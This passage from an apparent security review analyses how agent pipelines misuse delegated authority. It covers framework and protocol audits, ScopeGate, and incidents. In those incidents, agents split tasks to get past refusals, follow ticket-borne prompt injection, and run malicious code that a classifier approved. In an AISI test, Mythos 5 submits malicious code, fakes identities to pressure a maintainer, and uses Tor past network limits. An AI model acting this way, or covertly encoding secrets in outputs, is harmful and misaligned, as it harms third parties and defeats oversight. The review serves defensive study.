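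FIDES's first rule would not have caught any of this, because the contracts are genuine and the user is honest, so every input to plan B counts as trusted. Costa and colleagues observe that, with only the first rule in force, any release of confidential data happens in a trusted context and can be assumed to be intentional. In plan B, the orchestrator, not the user, intends the release. AgentDojo has no case of this kind, so the experiments don't measure how often the second rule would catch one in practice.

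The table also assumes that the contracts have a separate field for each fact. If they are written in ordinary prose, the formatter has to read the prices to find the dates, so FIDES blocks both summaries. DelegateGuard has the same problem.

### Releasing the honest summary

To publish a summary of such contracts, the company has to declassify the summary (clear it for release). FIDES can partly automate this by limiting the form of an answer. A quarantined model that may reply only "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit of information, and a policy can allow its release. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because few of the tasks needed it.

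The supplier review needs dates, which hold more information. A ten-year span has about 3,650 dates, enough to encode any three-digit price. The planner writes the question for the quarantined model, so an unaligned planner could ask for a date that encodes the price, where an honest one would ask for the delivery date. Restricting the form of the answer therefore gives much less protection when the planner is the adversary.

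*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which a model may suggest a value but trusted code must check it against trusted records and can then release it only to one named field. In the supplier review, the code could compare each date with the company's delivery schedule. A date that secretly encoded a price would almost always fail this check.

Other designs give the decision to another language model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. That would block even the honest review, because its dates come from the contracts. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output, then asks a model whether the influence is harmful. This question suits the supplier review better,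 but a model can answer it wrongly. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses such judgements to block a release or refer it to someone else, but never to permit one. That seems the right role for them when the orchestrator may be trying to fool the model making them.

The decision is therefore left to a person, who needs the authority to make contract terms public. The employee who asked for the review may not have that authority. The approver also needs to see the exact text and where it is going, because the orchestrator's description of the summary could be false. The label shows only that the text might contain prices, so the approver has to recognise any that are there, including one disguised as an order number.

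Approval to release a text must cover only that exact text. *Agent libOS* ties each approval to one agent, one sink, one exact payload and the versions of the sources behind that payload, and lets the agent use the approval only once. Without such limits, the orchestrator could get an accurate summary approved and then post a different one.

If the reviews are routine, the company could avoid prompt fatigue by having a person approve a fixed form once, with columns for supplier and delivery date. Trusted code would fill in the form from the delivery schedule, so no language model would write any of the published text. The approver would decide which columns outsiders may see, and a person would still review any summary that needed more than the form allows.

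## Audits of agent frameworks and protocols in use

Most of the defences in the last two sections are research prototypes. Companies usually build agents with published frameworks, which offer much less protection by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the source code of three of these frameworks in June 2026. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit lets agents use Stripe's payment services. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent sees, but by default none checks the values in a tool call against a policy before running the call.

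The "capability gate" in the title is this choice of tools. It is not a capability in Hardy's sense, because an agent that sees a tool can use it on anything the tool can reach.

### A refund to the wrong account

Suppose a shop's support agent has a refund tool that takes an amount and a destination account. The shop owes a customer $40, but the model calls the tool with a stranger's account number. It may have read a planted instruction in an email, or an unaligned orchestrator may have supplied the number. The framework checks that the agent has a refund tool and usually that the arguments have the right type. Both checks pass, and the tool uses the shop's credential to pay the stranger. The agent is a confused deputy because whoever chose the account had no right to the shop's money.

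LangChain looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's input. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but the tool can run without their approval. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error message to the model but raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and an API key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

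To test the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain's normal code a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment service, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. These are design choices rather than software bugs, and developers can add their own checks or require human approval. One researcher did the audit, which covers only the public code of three products. Stripe's remote service may perform additional checks.

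### ScopeGate

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call against a policy that the operator has written, and no language model takes part in the decision. It has five stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate denies any tool that the policy does not list.
2. **Authorisation.** It compares protected arguments, such as a destination account, with a list of permitted values.
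3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. Trusted software must supply the key, or ScopeGate denies the call.
5. **Default deny.** Only a call that passes every stage goes ahead, and any error counts as a denial.

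The table applies these stages to the refund tool, with a limit of $100.

| Check | $40 to the customer | $40 to a stranger | $4,000 to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: agent has the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Framework: arguments have the right type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Result with framework defaults** | **Paid** | **Paid** | **Paid** |
| ScopeGate: tool is in the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
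| ScopeGate: account is permitted | Yes | No | Yes |
| ScopeGate: amount is within the limit | Yes | – | No |
| ScopeGate: idempotency key is present | Yes | – | – |
| **Result with ScopeGate** | **Paid** | **Denied** | **Denied** |

In a shop with thousands of customers, the list of permitted accounts cannot be the same for every conversation. Trusted software would have to look up the customer's account in the order records and add it to the policy before the agent starts work.

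ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed test set, which included misspelled tool names, wrong data types and strange amounts. An earlier prototype had failed one of these tests because its money check accepted the special value "not a number". In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. An orchestrator could make far more than 40 attempts over months of daily work.

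Like Millstone and colleagues' monitor, ScopeGate handles a bad call the same way whatever its cause, even if someone has tampered with the model's weights. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the operator to keep model output out of the entire policy, even when writing it in advance. This is stricter than Progent, where a language model drafts the first rules, and it suits a pipeline whose orchestrator may be hostile.

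However, the published algorithm looks up its rules by tool name and has no rule about a request's task or caller. If the reader's file tool may open both contracts and payroll, plan A passes. To block it, the company would have to load a separate policy for supplier reviews that excludes payroll. The money limit also applies per call, so an orchestrator could make a hundred different refunds of $40, much as the purchasing agent in an earlier section exceeded its daily limit. Plan B passes too, because the portal is a permitted destination and ScopeGate does not track where the text came from.

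### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

The missing check matters more if models often propose unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which hostile text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. These figures count attempts rather than successful attacks, because the test environment blocked all real effects.

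Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Some flagships also had high rates, and the benchmark gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Still, the gap is large enough to concern a company that runs its subagents on cheaper models.

In a separate comparison of wording, Mistral Large attempted the hostile action at a rate of 0.027 when the text merely demanded it and 0.459 when the text made it look like part of the task. For GLM-4.7, the rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000. An unaligned orchestrator would naturally use the second kind of wording, since it assigns the tasks. But the comparison used one researcher's single-turn scenarios, and the hostile text came from outside content rather than from an orchestrator.

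### Eight requirements for delegation

*Delegation Without Trust*, the analysis by VotalAI staff, examines delegation between agents more directly. It applies its eight requirements to three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every right traces back to a human's grant | No | Partly |
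| Each delegation can only narrow rights | No | No |
| A stolen token is useless to another program | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly |
| Withdrawal of a right takes effect promptly | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident record links actions to grants | No | No |
| Software outside the model decides what to allow | No | Partly |

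The evidence differs by column. For LangGraph, the researchers ran a real workflow with a scripted agent and saw out-of-scope calls go through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. Their LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's, although the studies used different methods. This agreement is useful because VotalAI sells a product that fills this kind of gap.

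The MCP column is less certain, because a second table in the same paper reverses three of its marks. The second table gives MCP partial credit for its audit record and none for changing keys or withdrawing rights. The full mark for quick expiry is also generous, because MCP only recommends short-lived tokens. Both tables show that MCP does not make each delegation narrower than the last, the requirement that matters most for plan A.

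### What the wider literature leaves open

Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their September 2026 review. They derived seven requirements from 89 sources and compared those requirements with existing mechanisms. The main gaps they found were in runtime enforcement (checking each action just before it happens) and in limits on what an agent can accumulate through several permitted actions.

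Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services that cover part of the first gap. These services can identify the software making a request and restrict the kinds of tools or services it can use. They do not record which task justifies the request or whether the request is safe given what the agent did earlier.

The check is also hard to place. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, from just beside the model to inside the service that performs the action. A check beside the model has more information about the task, but an agent can avoid it by reaching the tool another way. A check inside the service is harder to avoid but often receives only the identity of the credential's holder. An unaligned orchestrator makes this tradeoff worse, because it may have written the task description that the check beside the model relies on.

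Plan B exploits the second gap. Database researchers have long known that a series of permitted queries can reveal a protected record. Surapani and colleagues argue that agents have the same problem in principle. They also argue that the usual remedies, such as adding noise to the answers, don't work for agents that combine emails, contracts and calendars. They list data labels, query budgets and human approval as possible directions, none of them settled. AgentCap's forbidden combinations address only part of the problem.

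The narrative review does not claim to cover the field systematically. It found no framework that applies the object-capability model all the way from the user to the tool.

### The Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent's software acts as a client and connects to servers that provide tools. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and a server to reject any token not issued for it. A server that calls another service must use a separate token for that service and must not pass on the one it received from the client.

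These rules stop a token for one service from working at another, but they don't require the server's own token to be narrower than the client's. If the client presents a token for contracts and the server then uses its own token for the whole document store, the server, like Hardy's compiler, has two sources of authority and has to choose the right one itself.

The protocol also has a rule specifically about confused deputies, which covers a narrower problem. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that acts as a proxy for another company's service and has a single fixed identity there:

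1. A user approves the proxy, and the other service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers its own client with the proxy and gets the user to follow a link.
3. The service recognises the proxy and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker, who can then act as the user.

The user approved the proxy for one client, and the proxy used that approval for another. To prevent this, the proxy must ask the user to approve each client separately before contacting the other service. The July revision deprecated the registration method that the attack uses, but some proxies remain exposed, according to the current edition of the guidance. Per-client approval does not help with plan A, because the user has already approved the pipeline's software as a client.

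The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional for developers. It recommends that servers communicating through a local program's standard input and output take credentials from their environment instead. A server that uses one such credential for every request has ambient authority.

Clients should request only the scopes they need. However, if a server does not specify any, the client should request every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to contain only basic ones. When a client later needs more, it asks for a new token that combines its earlier scopes with the ones it now needs:

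S_new = S_earlier ∪ S_needed

This saves the user from repeated requests, but it is the opposite of attenuation because the default request grows over time. For example, if the reader once needed the payroll scope for another job and the same client later needs an extra scope for a supplier review, it should request both. The authorisation server (the program that issues tokens) or the user can refuse.

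Many servers do not follow even the firm rules. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication. The researchers in that study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### OAuth token exchange

A pipeline needs a way to tell a service which agent is acting for whom. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines one. A program that has received a token can send it to an authorisation server and get back a new token for the next service.

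The new token can support either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the user, so the next service cannot detect that an agent is involved. A delegation token also identifies the current actor, which is the program now using the token. Each further exchange can add another actor and nest the earlier ones inside it, so the token keeps a history of the chain.

In the supplier review, suppose a finance director starts the task, the orchestrator delegates to the reader, and the reader requests payroll from the document service. If the authorisation server records every step, the token contains the following:

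| Part of the token | Value | Can the document service use it to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Finance director | Yes |
| Current actor | Reader | Yes |
| Earlier actor | Orchestrator | No |
| Scope | Read files | Yes |

The director and the reader are both authorized to access payroll. The orchestrator is not, but under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only" and services must ignore them in access decisions. The document service therefore opens the file, and plan A works even though the token correctly lists everyone involved. An investigator could later use the history to identify the agent that started the chain.

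Plan A can still fail earlier, when the reader exchanges its token. The standard allows the authorisation server to issue a narrower token that covers only contracts, but doesn't require it to, and the request doesn't have to specify a scope. Revoking the original token also doesn't automatically cancel the tokens issued from it, whereas DelegateGuard cancels every grant derived from a revoked one.

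Two drafts propose ways to make the record more consistent, but neither is an adopted standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposes a common way to represent actors across several kinds of token, because existing standards do not define one. *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Yuan, 2025), which has expired, proposed carrying the chain of calls between agents inside a token.

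### The Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents, including agents from different companies. Version 1.0.0 came out in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY develops identity software meant to work alongside A2A, so it has an interest in pointing out what the protocol lacks.

A2A requires an agent to check authorisation for every operation it receives, but leaves the agent's developer to decide what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. One subagent may therefore check every file name while another accepts any request from a known orchestrator. The second subagent has the same weakness as SAGA's contact policies, which control who may contact an agent but not what they may ask for.

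An A2A agent that needs more authority to continue can put its task in the AUTH_REQUIRED state, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists among the task states in version 1.0. The request goes to the agent that sent the task, which in a pipeline is the orchestrator. This is safe only if something other than the orchestrator, such as the user or an authorisation server, decides whether to grant the request. AGNTCY notes that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what should happen when an agent needs authority it does not have.

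A2A also makes it hard to inspect a subagent from outside. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents as "potentially opaque", and they can work together without revealing their memory or tools. This is convenient for vendors, but a company that uses another firm's agent may be unable to find out what standing credentials it has, which add to what the orchestrator can reach.

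### Recording identity and narrowing rights

| Protocol | Records who acts for whom? | Narrows rights at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Only partly, with no record of the chain between agents | No. It ties each token to one server, and a client's requested scopes can grow |
| OAuth token exchange | Yes, if the authorisation server issues delegation tokens | Only if the authorisation server chooses to |
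| A2A 1.0 | It identifies the caller, but each agent sets its own rules | No |

A company could add the missing rule to token exchange without changing the standard. If Sₖ is the scope of the token an agent presents, the authorisation server would refuse to issue a new one unless

Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ

As with macaroons, this would stop plan A only if the user's software limited the first token to contracts and the reader had no payroll credential of its own. Plan B would still work, because a token for contracts covers both prices and delivery dates, and none of the three protocols tracks whether either ends up in the text the publisher posts.

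## Incidents and demonstrations in deployed systems

Few public accounts describe agents misusing authority outside research experiments, and several of these come from companies writing about their own products or selling a remedy. The closest known case to a harmful director using safety-trained subagents is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

### The espionage campaign

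Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some instances of Claude divided each intrusion into technical tasks, and others carried them out. The operators' instructions made the orchestrator unaligned, even though it ran on a model trained to refuse such work.

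The operators got past that training by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and by using a framework that gave each subagent a task that "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", in Anthropic's words. Anthropic does not say how much each method contributed, so the campaign can't confirm the OS-Blind finding that dividing the work is enough to remove most refusals.

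The agents used tools the attackers supplied and had no authorized access to the targets' systems. They got in by finding weaknesses and collecting credentials, then tried those credentials on other systems. People made the larger decisions, such as when to move from scouting to intrusion and which data to take.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check all its results.

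Narrower grants inside the framework would not have helped, because the attackers ran it and could write any root grant they liked. The targets were better placed to limit the damage, because a stolen credential is much less useful if it opens only one service and works only from the machine it was issued to. Anthropic does not report which credentials opened which systems, so it is unclear how many intrusions such restrictions would have prevented.

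The model provider could also intervene, because it received the requests from all the subagents. Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, although each task looked ordinary. This gives some support for judging subagents' actions together, as a single history. However, Anthropic sees only how Claude is used, and attackers could divide their work among several providers.

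Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret the case, and it argues in the same report that the abilities the attackers misused make Claude crucial for defence. The report names no targets and includes no transcripts, so outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% estimate.

### ServiceNow's agents

In the second case, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated an attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's system of agents for business software. An honest administrator directed the agents, but an attacker could influence them through the text of a support ticket.

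One agent could read and summarise tickets, and a second could read, create and change records. By default, agents deployed in the same channel joined the same team and could find each other, so an agent could recruit another to finish a job it could not finish itself. They also ran by default with the rights of whoever started the conversation, in this case an administrator.

Costello created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to plant instructions in a ticket. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the agent recruited the second one. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, an agent gave a malicious user the administrator role.

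The leak would probably not have happened if the agents had been granted access only to the ticket the administrator asked about, because neither could then have opened the restricted one. AppOmni recommends a coarser limit, with agents put in separate teams by task. This applies Miller's rule that only connectivity begets connectivity, since the ticket reader could no longer reach the more powerful agent. AppOmni concedes that an attacker could still misuse the capabilities of agents within one team. It also recommends that a user approve each action by tools that change records or send email.

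ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello likewise told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of default settings. AppOmni describes no attack on a real customer, and it sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about how common or urgent the problem is, but less of a reason to doubt the demonstration, which used documented settings and which ServiceNow did not dispute.

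### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the research institute AI Now published a demonstration called Friendly Fire. An honest user asked a coding agent to check an open-source library for security problems. An attacker had altered the library, so the agent also read the attacker's text.

The agent could run commands on the user's machine, in a mode where an AI classifier approves many of them in place of the user. The altered library made a malicious program look like part of the security review, and the agent ran it.

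The same attack worked on Claude Code with three Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it but ran it anyway. AI Now reports that it repeated the attack successfully many times but gives no success rate. The demonstration ended once the program had run. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

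An agent that could only read the library would have been safe from this attack. But reviewers often need to run code to test it, so this limit would make some reviews less useful. The usual compromise is to run the code in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. AI Now doubts that sandboxes are enough, citing past flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. It also doubts that people approving every command would catch the attack.

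The demonstration is good evidence against relying on a classifier to approve commands. It did not include a sandbox escape, so it provides little evidence about how well a sandbox with no credentials or network access would contain the damage. AI Now advises keeping agents away from untrusted data if they can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. This is another way to narrow authority, and it resembles Meta's Rule of Two. AI Now opposes the rapid adoption of AI for cyber defence and published the demonstration to support that position.

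### The AISI cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026, it directed agents to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data on a simulated network. Nobody asked the agents to harm anyone, and AISI describes no outside attacker.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour, to measure what the models could do. It did not specifically tell the agents not to use the internet in this way or deceive people.

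The agents used this access against people who had nothing to do with the test. The table's count of nine affected runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and matches AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
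| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. The runs were meant to be independent, but every agent could read and write on the same public website, so they could pass on access. The same could happen in a pipeline that keeps its subagents apart but lets them all use the web.

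Narrower authority would probably have prevented most of this. The agents needed to download tools, but not to open accounts or submit code to other people's projects. A rule could have allowed downloads from approved sites and blocked everything else. It would also have had to cover every route out, because one agent used the Tor anonymity network to bypass some network restrictions. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests, together with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In an October article, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

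AISI groups its incident with others that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported. OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Replaying the incident

Researchers can test the explanations suggested in a case report by replaying the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was using, then let the model continue with simulated tools so that its actions could not affect anyone.

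Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. When questioned separately with the same information, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section that explicitly prohibited the attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%.

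When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the reasons in their written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. For most of the other models, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Restricting access should therefore matter most for the first group, which would presumably attack more often if the obstacles were removed.

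The low rates for newer Claude models are harder to interpret, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real tools. Anthropic makes most of these models and AISI designed the original test, so both have a stake in how the results are explained. They shared findings while investigating, and AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an outside evaluator, for review.

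### Sorting the cases

Plan A (the payroll request) is a confused deputy attack, while plan B (the published prices) uses only permitted steps. The table applies the confused deputy test to the main harmful step in each case, and counts whoever wrote the planted text as the caller.

| Case | Main harmful step | Did the caller have the right? | Did the agent have the right? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
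| ServiceNow | Reading a restricted ticket | No | Yes | Like plan A |
| Friendly Fire | Running a program on the user's machine | No | Yes | Like plan A |
| Espionage campaign | Entering a target's systems | No | No | Neither, but closest to plan B |
| AISI test | Submitting malicious code to a public project | No separate caller | It had access but no permission | Neither |

Like plan B, the espionage campaign got past the safety filter because each request looked ordinary and the harm came from the combination. But the company in plan B has authorised every step, while the campaign's targets had authorised none of the intrusions. A defence that tracked permissions inside the attackers' framework would have had no legitimate rights to enforce.

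In the AISI test, the agent's network connection let it take actions that its task did not permit, and some of those actions were openly harmful on their own. The agent was not using its authority for someone else. But one part of the attack would have resembled plan A if it had worked, because the agent tried to get other people's AI coding tools to run malicious code with their owners' permissions.

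None of the four cases is plan B in the strict sense. This may be because such attacks are rare, but they would also be hard to notice. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign because the activity was sustained, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic through Tor. A single supplier review sent to the usual portal would involve neither sustained activity nor unusual traffic.

Incidents can easily go unnoticed, even when a developer searches its own records for them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January, and Anthropic found that set only in August, while preparing material for METR.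 It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful estimate of how often agents do this. The first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, so most of the rest probably gave the model no opportunity. AISI's figure of 9 in 43 runs does not apply to ordinary use either, because it comes from one difficult challenge with safeguards off. Public catalogues cannot give a rate because they do not count total uses. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) records that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident entries from May to July 2026, but that number depends on which events people noticed and reported, as well as on how many occurred.

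The judgements above about narrower authority are also predictions, because nobody reran these cases with a smaller grant and everything else unchanged. The AISI replay changed what the model was told but left its access the same. Such predictions also assume that the limit is enforced, which it was not in Anthropic's four incidents. The test designers meant to run Claude without internet access, which would have prevented the incidents, but a configuration error connected it anyway.
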